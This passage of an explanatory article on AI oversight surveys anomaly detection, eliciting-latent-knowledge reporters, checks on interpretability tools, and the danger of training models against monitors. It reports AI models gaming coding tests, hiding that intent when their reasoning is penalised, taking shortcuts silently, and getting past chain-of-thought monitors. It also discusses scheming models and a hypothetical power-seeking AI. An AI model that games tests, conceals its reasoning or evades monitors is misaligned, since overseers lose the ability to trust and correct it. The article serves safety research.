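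The June 2026 post says that neither ARC nor anyone else has turned this hope into a well-defined mathematical conjecture, and its author could not begin to explain how the method would work. Matolcsi doubts that "the usual reason" can be usefully defined. Suppose a thief attacks with tiny robots that never appeared in training, and the vault's AI system defeats them and honestly saves the diamond. The mechanism is new, so a strict detector would raise a false alarm. A looser detector might miss real treachery, because a scheming model that finally betrays its owner is arguably still acting for its usual reason, to gain power.

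Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, tested simpler detectors on quirky models of the kind Mallen and colleagues trained. The detectors worked well on some tasks, but none was effective across all the models and tasks. Johnston and colleagues think such methods may be useful where little is at stake, but high-stakes uses probably need better detectors and tests.

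Anomaly detection is optional in ARC's current plan and mostly on hold while ARC works on explaining why models perform well. Without it, developers could still estimate how often a model does something that a careful detector would recognise as catastrophic. This would help with rare failures that are easy to recognise once they happen, but much less with a model that can make a catastrophe look safe.

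### The odds

When Christiano returned to ARC in August 2026, he said its plan rests on two bets. The first is that everything a computation does has a good explanation, which he thinks is very likely. Mathematicians and physicists have often been surprised by the results of a calculation, but they have nearly always eventually worked out why. The second bet is that explaining a behaviour is not much harder than finding it by training, which he thinks is less likely than not.

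He gave ARC about a 10 per cent chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. Those goals are to find explanations of trained models automatically and efficiently, to do the same for models trained on real data, and to use the explanations to answer questions that sampling can't. He believes success would greatly reduce the risk of AI taking control from people. Allowing for the likelihood of failure and some smaller benefits, he estimated that ARC's work over the next few years would cut the risk by about a fiftieth, for example from 20 to 19.6 per cent.

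In 2025, Matolcsi put the ambitious plan's chance of success at roughly zero and said that his colleagues usually estimated 10 to 20 per cent. He wrote before the results on wide random networks, but those results don't answer his main objections, which concern trained models and real data. He and Christiano both based their figures only on judgement. A 10 per cent chance can still justify the work if the other methods may fail, but a developer could not base a release decision on it.

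ARC's approach is at least easier to check than most long-term research. Christiano thought there was a significant chance that, if the approach fails, this will become clear within 6 to 12 months, and ARC is prepared to abandon any method that doesn't scale as well as training does. The 432-parameter network is an obvious test. ARC would consider it a major breakthrough if a mechanistic estimate of the network's accuracy matched sampling, and Matolcsi said a single method that could explain several small networks trained on different tasks would give him hope for the rest of the plan.

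## How to check a finding nobody can confirm by reading, and whether to train on it

Probes, descriptions, auditing agents and ARC's estimates all produce findings about a model. People who can't follow the model's reasoning can't confirm a finding by reading it, so they need other evidence that the tool is right. How strong that evidence must be depends on what they do with the finding. Training the model to get a better reading from the tool requires stronger evidence than raising an alarm does.

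### Invented structure

Christiano and colleagues warn that a tool can create the structure its users are looking for instead of finding it in the model. If one neuron represents whether the diamond is in the room, a reporter only has to read that neuron, so it can be simple and have little capacity to compute an answer of its own. If the concept is a very complicated function of the model's internals, the reporter must be complicated too, and may then compute a plausible answer instead of reading the model's. In what they consider the worst case, finding the concept takes a more complicated function than the predictor itself.

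Even a simple tool can produce a false finding. Suppose a researcher trains a linear probe that takes 1,000 activations as input, using only 500 labelled examples. The probe has more weights than there are examples, so it can almost always fit every label, even labels assigned by coin toss. Testing it on new examples exposes this mistake, because a probe trained on random labels will do no better than chance. The same test doesn't expose a human simulator, which also gets new examples right as long as people can label them correctly.

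The invented answer is also likely to convince people, since it uses familiar concepts and matches what they expected. Researchers therefore need checks that give different results for an invented answer and a true one.

### Facts planted in advance

The most direct check is to plant a fact in a model and see whether the tool finds it. People need to understand only that fact. The hidden-objective game tested auditors this way, and much of the evidence about deception probes comes from models that researchers trained to keep a secret. The difficulty is making sure the tool can't get the answer from somewhere else.

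Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues studied this problem for explainer models in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025). They began with test questions from earlier research, such as which currency a country uses. An explainer trained on LatentQA read the activations of Llama, an open model, and answered 64 per cent of the questions correctly on average. An ordinary copy of Llama, given the text and the question but no activations, also scored 64 per cent. With Ministral, another open model, the ordinary copy scored 68 per cent and the explainer 61. The questions had real answers and the explainers often got them right, but the scores were no evidence that the explainers had learned anything from the activations beyond what the text said.

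Li and colleagues then invented people and trained the target model on their biographies. Each person had six attributes, including a country, a favourite food and a favourite sport. There were three versions:

| Invented people | Countries the LatentQA explainer got right | Countries guessed from the text alone |
|---|---|---|
| Attributes that fit the stereotype of the name | 72% | 36% |
| The same attributes, shuffled among the people | 3% | 2% |
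| Made-up names and made-up attributes | 0% | 0% |

The second row shows that the explainer's apparent success in the first came mostly from guessing based on names. When it read activations from the model trained on the shuffled biographies, its answers matched the original, stereotyped attributes better than the ones the model had learned. In the third version, it scored zero on all six attributes, although the target model had learned them.

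They also reversed the experiment by teaching the made-up facts to the explainer instead of the target. An explainer that reported only what the target knew would have scored zero. This one averaged 27 per cent, ranging from 12 to 45 per cent across attributes. When both models had learned made-up facts, the average was 24 per cent. So the explainer scored about as well when the target hadn't learned the facts as when it had.

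These experiments used models with about 8 billion parameters and two methods of describing activations, and Activation Oracles have since done better on questions about invented people. The study is therefore stronger evidence against the usual tests than against explainers in general. Li and colleagues suggest another test that doesn't need invented people. Researchers would collect inputs on which the target and the explainer give different answers, then check whether the explainer's answer changes when it receives the target's activations. A program could run this test on thousands of inputs.

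Researchers can plant only facts they can think of and describe, so a tool's record on planted facts is weak evidence of how well it finds concepts that people don't have. Better experiments can't remove this limit. A fact planted through brief extra training may also be easier or harder to find than one the model picked up over months.

### Networks with nothing to find

Another check is to run the tool where it ought to fail. A network with random weights has learned nothing, so if a tool finds as much in it as in a trained network, the findings don't come from what the trained network learned. This check requires people to know how the network was made, but not how it works.

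*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) applied the check to sparse autoencoders trained on transformers, the type of network behind current language models. It scored descriptions of the autoencoders' features using the kind of scores that Bills, Paulo and their colleagues developed. Descriptions of features from transformers with random weights could score surprisingly close to those from fully trained ones.

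The descriptions of the random network can be true. A random network still carries information about its input from layer to layer, so a feature may well be active whenever the text contains a particular word. The paper offers two possible explanations. The text may already have a structure that sparse autoencoders can separate and that random layers preserve, or the layers themselves may amplify or create such structure. In either case, a description can be accurate without revealing anything the network learned in training.

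A developer should therefore compare a trained model's score with a random model's. Suppose descriptions of the trained model score 0.80 on average and descriptions of the random one score 0.75. The 0.80 is weaker evidence of understanding than it sounds, because most of it would be there if the model had learned nothing. The difference of 0.05 is a better, though still rough, guide to how much the tool reveals about the trained model.

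Christiano and colleagues propose a related check for reporters. A direct translator depends on many details of one predictor. For example, it might check for a diamond by comparing the 38th and 187th nodes of the predictor's Bayes net. If those nodes are rearranged, its answers become gibberish. A human simulator needs only the video, so it keeps giving sensible answers for any predictor that represents the video in the same way. A reporter that works equally well on many unrelated predictors is therefore suspicious, and training could penalise it.

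A bad reporter could pass this check by memorising what its own predictor looks like, then acting as a human simulator when it recognised that predictor and giving nonsense otherwise. Memorising a large, messy network would take a lot of parameters, so a penalty on complexity might rule this out. But some huge predictors are simple to describe, such as a simulation of many atoms that all obey the same few laws, and the reporter would then only need to memorise a short description.

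### Changing the internals

A tool's finding usually implies something about what would happen if the model's internals were different, so researchers can test it by changing them. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues replaced "rabbit" with "mouse" in a description of Claude's activations and altered the activations to match, and Claude's rhyme changed too. That result is better evidence for the description than how plausible it sounds.

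Christiano and colleagues imagine a simple predictor in which one neuron represents the diamond being in the room after 10 minutes and another represents it being there after 11, with a large weight connecting them. If that interpretation is right, lowering the first neuron's activation should lower the second's. It should also change predictions about anything else that depends on the diamond, such as the reading of a scale under the pedestal that nobody watching the camera can see. If the first neuron instead represents "a person thinks there is a diamond", lowering its activation should change the prediction of what the owner believes, but not the scale's predicted reading.

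This check relies on people knowing what follows from the diamond being gone, such as a lighter pedestal. They don't need to know how the predictor works out the weight, and a program can do the measuring. But if a theft exploits physics nobody has discovered, people may not know which predictions should change.

The experiment also needs a comparison with equally large changes in random directions. If lowering the neuron changes the predicted weight in 90 cases out of 100 and random changes do so in 5, the effect is specific to that neuron. If random changes do so in 85, the researchers may just be damaging the network. Christiano had the same reservation about the curve detector experiment.

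A failed prediction is harder to interpret. The network may store the same fact in several places, so changing one has little effect. Bajwa and Poesio also found that the direction that best detects a behaviour is not necessarily the best one for changing it. A probe that fails this check may still be a good detector, but its developer has less reason to believe that the model uses the information the probe detects.

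### Consistency across inputs

A reporter can also make errors that show up only when researchers compare its answers. Suppose two plans for the SmartVault are nearly identical and produce nearly identical footage, except that in one of them a screen in front of the camera slips for a moment. If the reporter mentions tampering only for that plan, it is probably reporting what a person would notice. To make this comparison, researchers need to know how the world normally behaves, but they don't need to follow the predictor's reasoning.

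Other inconsistencies are statistical. Christiano and colleagues give an example in which a reporter mixes a person's beliefs with the predictor's. For instance, a person might think that a vault acting at random has a 1 per cent chance of protecting the diamond, and a separate 1 per cent chance of tampering with the camera so that the diamond appears safe. The vault is in fact much more capable than that, and the predictor accounts for this, so it might give a 50 per cent chance that the diamond will appear safe.

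A human simulator takes the predictor's 50 per cent probability that the diamond will appear safe, then reasons as the person would. If the diamond appears safe, the person considers protection and tampering about equally likely, so the simulator gives each a probability of about 25 per cent. The person thinks it would be a remarkable coincidence for both to happen, so the simulator gives that only about 0.25 per cent. But if the two were independent, they would happen together 6.25 per cent of the time, which is 25 times as often. No single answer looks wrong, but together they suggest that the simulator is combining the predictor's picture of the world with the person's.

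The two events may actually be related, for instance because the vault has the resources for only one of them. Christiano and colleagues argue that the human simulator's answers would still make the events look more mutually exclusive than the direct translator's would.

But a bad reporter can learn to look consistent. It could even make its answers look more consistent than the truth, since the person's beliefs about the world contain errors. Christiano and colleagues suspect that such a strategy always exists, because otherwise consistency alone would be enough to establish the truth.

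The amount of computation the strategy takes is then what matters. Detectives question suspects separately because people who can't communicate find it hard to keep a false story straight. Similarly, a reporter that doesn't know which other inputs the researchers will compare with the current one must give an answer that fits all of them. Computer scientists have shown that two separated witnesses can convince a questioner of far more than one witness could, because lying consistently is much harder for them. Telling the truth might therefore take a reporter less computation than any other way to pass. Christiano and colleagues hope for this but don't rely on it, because looking consistent depends mainly on what people believe, and for a large enough predictor that could take less computation than translating its internals.

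### Several reporters at once

If no single check is enough, a developer can train several reporters and reject a plan when any of them reports tampering, even if all the others disagree. Christiano and colleagues would do this first if somebody handed them a powerful AI system with little time to prepare. They reason that a reporter that does well in training and fails later has probably learned to say what a person would believe, and a person would not have noticed anything wrong.

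As with auditors, the benefit depends on whether the reporters make the same mistakes. Suppose each one misses 20 per cent of cases of tampering and raises a false alarm on 1 per cent of honest plans. If five reporters miss cases independently, the chance that they all miss the same one is

0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.00032

or about 0.03 per cent. If they all share one flaw that accounts for every miss, five reporters still miss 20 per cent, exactly as one would. The table also includes a case in between, where a shared flaw causes a quarter of each reporter's misses and the rest are independent.

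| Reporters | Missed by all, no shared flaw | Missed by all, flaw behind a quarter of misses | Missed by all, flaw behind every miss | Honest plans flagged by at least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 20% | 1% |
| 2 | 4% | 7.4% | 20% | 2.0% |
| 5 | 0.03% | 5.0% | 20% | 4.9% |
| 10 | 0.00001% | 5.0% | 20% | 9.6% |

Even with the smaller shared flaw, 5 per cent of cases go uncaught however many reporters are used, while false alarms keep increasing as reporters are added (the last column assumes that false alarms are independent). After the first few reporters, making them different from one another is more useful than adding more.

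Reporters trained on the same human labels are likely to share the most important flaw. If each has learned to report what people believe, they will all miss tampering that people can't detect. Christiano and colleagues would therefore vary the penalties, the architectures and the people who supply the labels, and include a small amount of data checked with extreme care. They would train some reporters on data the predictor has never seen, so that it can't reliably predict what the people judging it can notice. An AI critic could point out how a label might be wrong, and people would drop any label the critic made them doubt.

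However, they would not reward reporters for disagreeing with one another. When only one reporter raises an alarm, the reason to trust it is that nothing in training encourages a reporter to do so. That reason no longer holds once a reporter learns to sound alarming or to be different for its own sake.

An independent explainer that works well can be hard to get. A model from a different family should have different knowledge and blind spots from the target, but it may read the target's activations poorly. When Li and colleagues trained Ministral to read Llama's activations, it correctly answered at most 20 per cent of any kind of question, while a copy of Llama answered 41 to 84 per cent.

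A developer can measure how often two reporters miss the same planted cases without understanding either reporter. That rate may not hold for cases nobody could plant. Christiano and colleagues thought that using many reporters can make a system significantly safer, but they were pessimistic about the combined methods for models that have learned to pursue goals or build other models internally.

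### Detecting, selecting and training

So far the model has stayed the same while researchers tested the tool. A developer who uses a reading to change the model, or to choose between models, puts more pressure on the tool's mistakes. There are three main options:

- **Detecting.** The reading triggers an alarm or blocks an action, and has no effect on the model.
- **Selecting.** The developer produces several models or plans and keeps the one with the best reading.
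- **Training.** The reading becomes part of the loss or the reward, so training changes the model's weights to improve it.

Selection adds risk because each retry gives the detector another chance to miss a deceptive model. Suppose a detector misses 20 per cent of deceptive models, and a training method always produces deceptive ones. The first model has a 20 per cent chance of passing. If the developer discards each model that fails and trains another, up to ten in total, the chance that one passes is 1 − 0.8<sup>10</sup>, or 89 per cent, assuming that the detector's mistakes are independent. The detector's error rate hasn't changed, but a pass is now much weaker evidence that the model isn't deceptive. The SmartVault's search through many plans has the same problem on a larger scale.

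Training is the hardest test of a tool's reading. Picking the best of 1,000 models applies about 10 bits of selection. Training can take many thousands of steps, each of which adjusts a very large number of weights to improve the score. This makes it very effective at finding errors in the tool that the model can exploit.

Training a model to score better on a deception probe can make it more honest, or it can change the model's activations so that the probe no longer detects dishonesty. The developer can't tell from the score which has happened, and training will tend towards whichever is easier to reach. The developer may end up with a model that is still dishonest and a probe that no longer works on it.

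thezvi, in *The Most Forbidden Technique*, turns this into a rule for developers: train on the final output and never on the signal used to find out whether the model is misbehaving. The argument applies to any such signal, but most of the evidence comes from chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers.

### Penalties on written reasoning

OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (March 2025) described an experiment with models that cheat on programming tasks, for example by subverting the tests meant to check their work. The models often stated their intention in their reasoning, sometimes as plainly as "Let's hack", and a second AI model could catch them by reading it. When OpenAI penalised such thoughts, most of the misbehaviour continued and the models hid their intent.

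*CoT Monitoring* also reports that adding the monitor to the reward could produce more capable and better aligned agents, as long as the optimization wasn't too strong. The monitor could be a weaker model than the one it monitored. A complete ban on training against a monitor would give up these gains. But developers can't reliably tell in advance how much optimization is too much, and the monitor is one of the tools they would use to find out.

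*Predicting When RL Training Breaks Chain of Thought* divides the reward into a part that depends only on the final output, such as passing a set of tests, and a part that depends only on the written reasoning, such as a monitor's penalty. It assumes that models start out transparent, because current ones tend to write down every critical step when a problem is difficult. If cheating is the easiest way to pass the tests, the first part of the reward favours cheating while the second penalises writing about it, so a model can satisfy both by cheating and not mentioning it. If the model can't cheat on the task, the two parts needn't conflict.

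Google reported a case of this kind in October 2026. To estimate the effect of training on written reasoning, it analysed a small existing training run that was not part of any production model. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026):

| Change during the training run | |
|---|---|
| Terms related to hacking in the written reasoning | down 61% |
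| Signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions | up 26% |
| Share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them | from 11.2% to 36.4% |

Anyone who looked only at how openly the model discussed shortcuts would have seen a large improvement while the behaviour was getting worse. If the 26 per cent rise reflects an equal rise in actual shortcuts, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number taken silently roughly quadrupled, from about 11 to about 46.

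Google also did a comparable run without this direct training pressure on the reasoning. Mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which is fairly good evidence that the pressure caused the fall. But one small run can't establish how large the effect would be elsewhere, or that the model meant to conceal anything. Training could have removed the mentions without giving the model any reason to hide them.

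Google's policy is to avoid training directly against its monitors or using their reports as a training signal. It does use the reports to repair the tasks that models train on, according to a passage quoted in thezvi's *Gemini 4 Argon*. If a monitor catches a model cheating on a test, engineers can fix the test. The next model then has less to gain from cheating, and no reward depends on what that model writes. This is a sensible compromise. Anthropic's researchers did something similar when they used descriptions of activations to find faulty translations and then corrected the data.

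The compromise doesn't remove the pressure completely. If engineers keep changing the tasks until the monitor stops finding anything, they are selecting on its readings, though much more slowly than training would. thezvi thinks practices like Google's have so far been too weak to do much damage, but that other factors, possibly including indirect pressure, are making written reasoning harder to monitor. Gemini 4 Argon can often get past a monitor of this kind when it has a motive to, but doing so makes it worse at hard tasks.

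### Rewards that come from the internals

Information may be more likely to survive training on activations than training on written reasoning. A model can leave a sentence out of its reasoning with little effect on its performance, but it may need an internal representation of a fact to act on that fact. Removing the representation could make the model less capable, and training would then be somewhat less likely to remove it. This protection may be weak, because a linear probe measures a single direction among thousands, and the model may be able to represent the same fact in a form the probe doesn't detect.

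A developer can make this harder by running the probe on a frozen copy of the original model. The copy processes the new model's answers, and the probe reads the copy's activations. Training changes only the new model, so the representations that the probe learned to recognise stay the same. The new model can still learn to write answers that the probe misjudges. The approach is most promising where somebody can check the results independently. For example, if the reward is meant to reduce invented citations, a program can look up whether the cited works exist.

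Christiano and colleagues want a reporter that stays reliable under much stronger pressure, because they hope to use it in training. They illustrate the plan with Cakey, an imaginary AI system that gets a score from 1 to 10 for each cake it bakes. Once Cakey becomes clever enough, it seizes power and forces everyone to rate its cakes 10 forever. To avoid this, people with AI assistants would score predicted futures using a reporter's answers to plain questions, such as whether the people in them are alive and safe. A new system would then train on those scores. If the reporter were a human simulator, the training would reward futures that only look safe, which is the original SmartVault problem.

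They add that even a perfect reward would not be enough, because a model might behave well throughout training and seek power afterwards. ARC's newer plan trains a model to lower the estimated probability of a catastrophe. It likewise needs an estimate that stays accurate while the model is being trained to lower it.

Training a model on an interpretability tool's readings doesn't require people to follow the model's reasoning, so it is compatible with the requirement not to rely on human understanding. The training may still not work, and checks that the tool passed beforehand are weak evidence that it did, because the model has changed since then. The developer has to repeat the checks after training, preferably with tools that weren't used in it.

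A developer with five reporters could train on three and hold back two. Suppose all five flag 10 per cent of the model's actions before training. If the three flag 1 per cent afterwards and the other two still flag 10 per cent, the model has probably learned to avoid being flagged by the three instead of changing its behaviour. If all five fall to 1 per cent, the improvement is more likely to be real, unless the reporters share a flaw. The two held-back reporters work as a check only while their readings don't influence the model. A developer who discards each run they reject and trains again is selecting for models that pass them. After ten attempts, a pass from a reporter that misses 20 per cent of deceptive models is very weak evidence that the model isn't deceptive.
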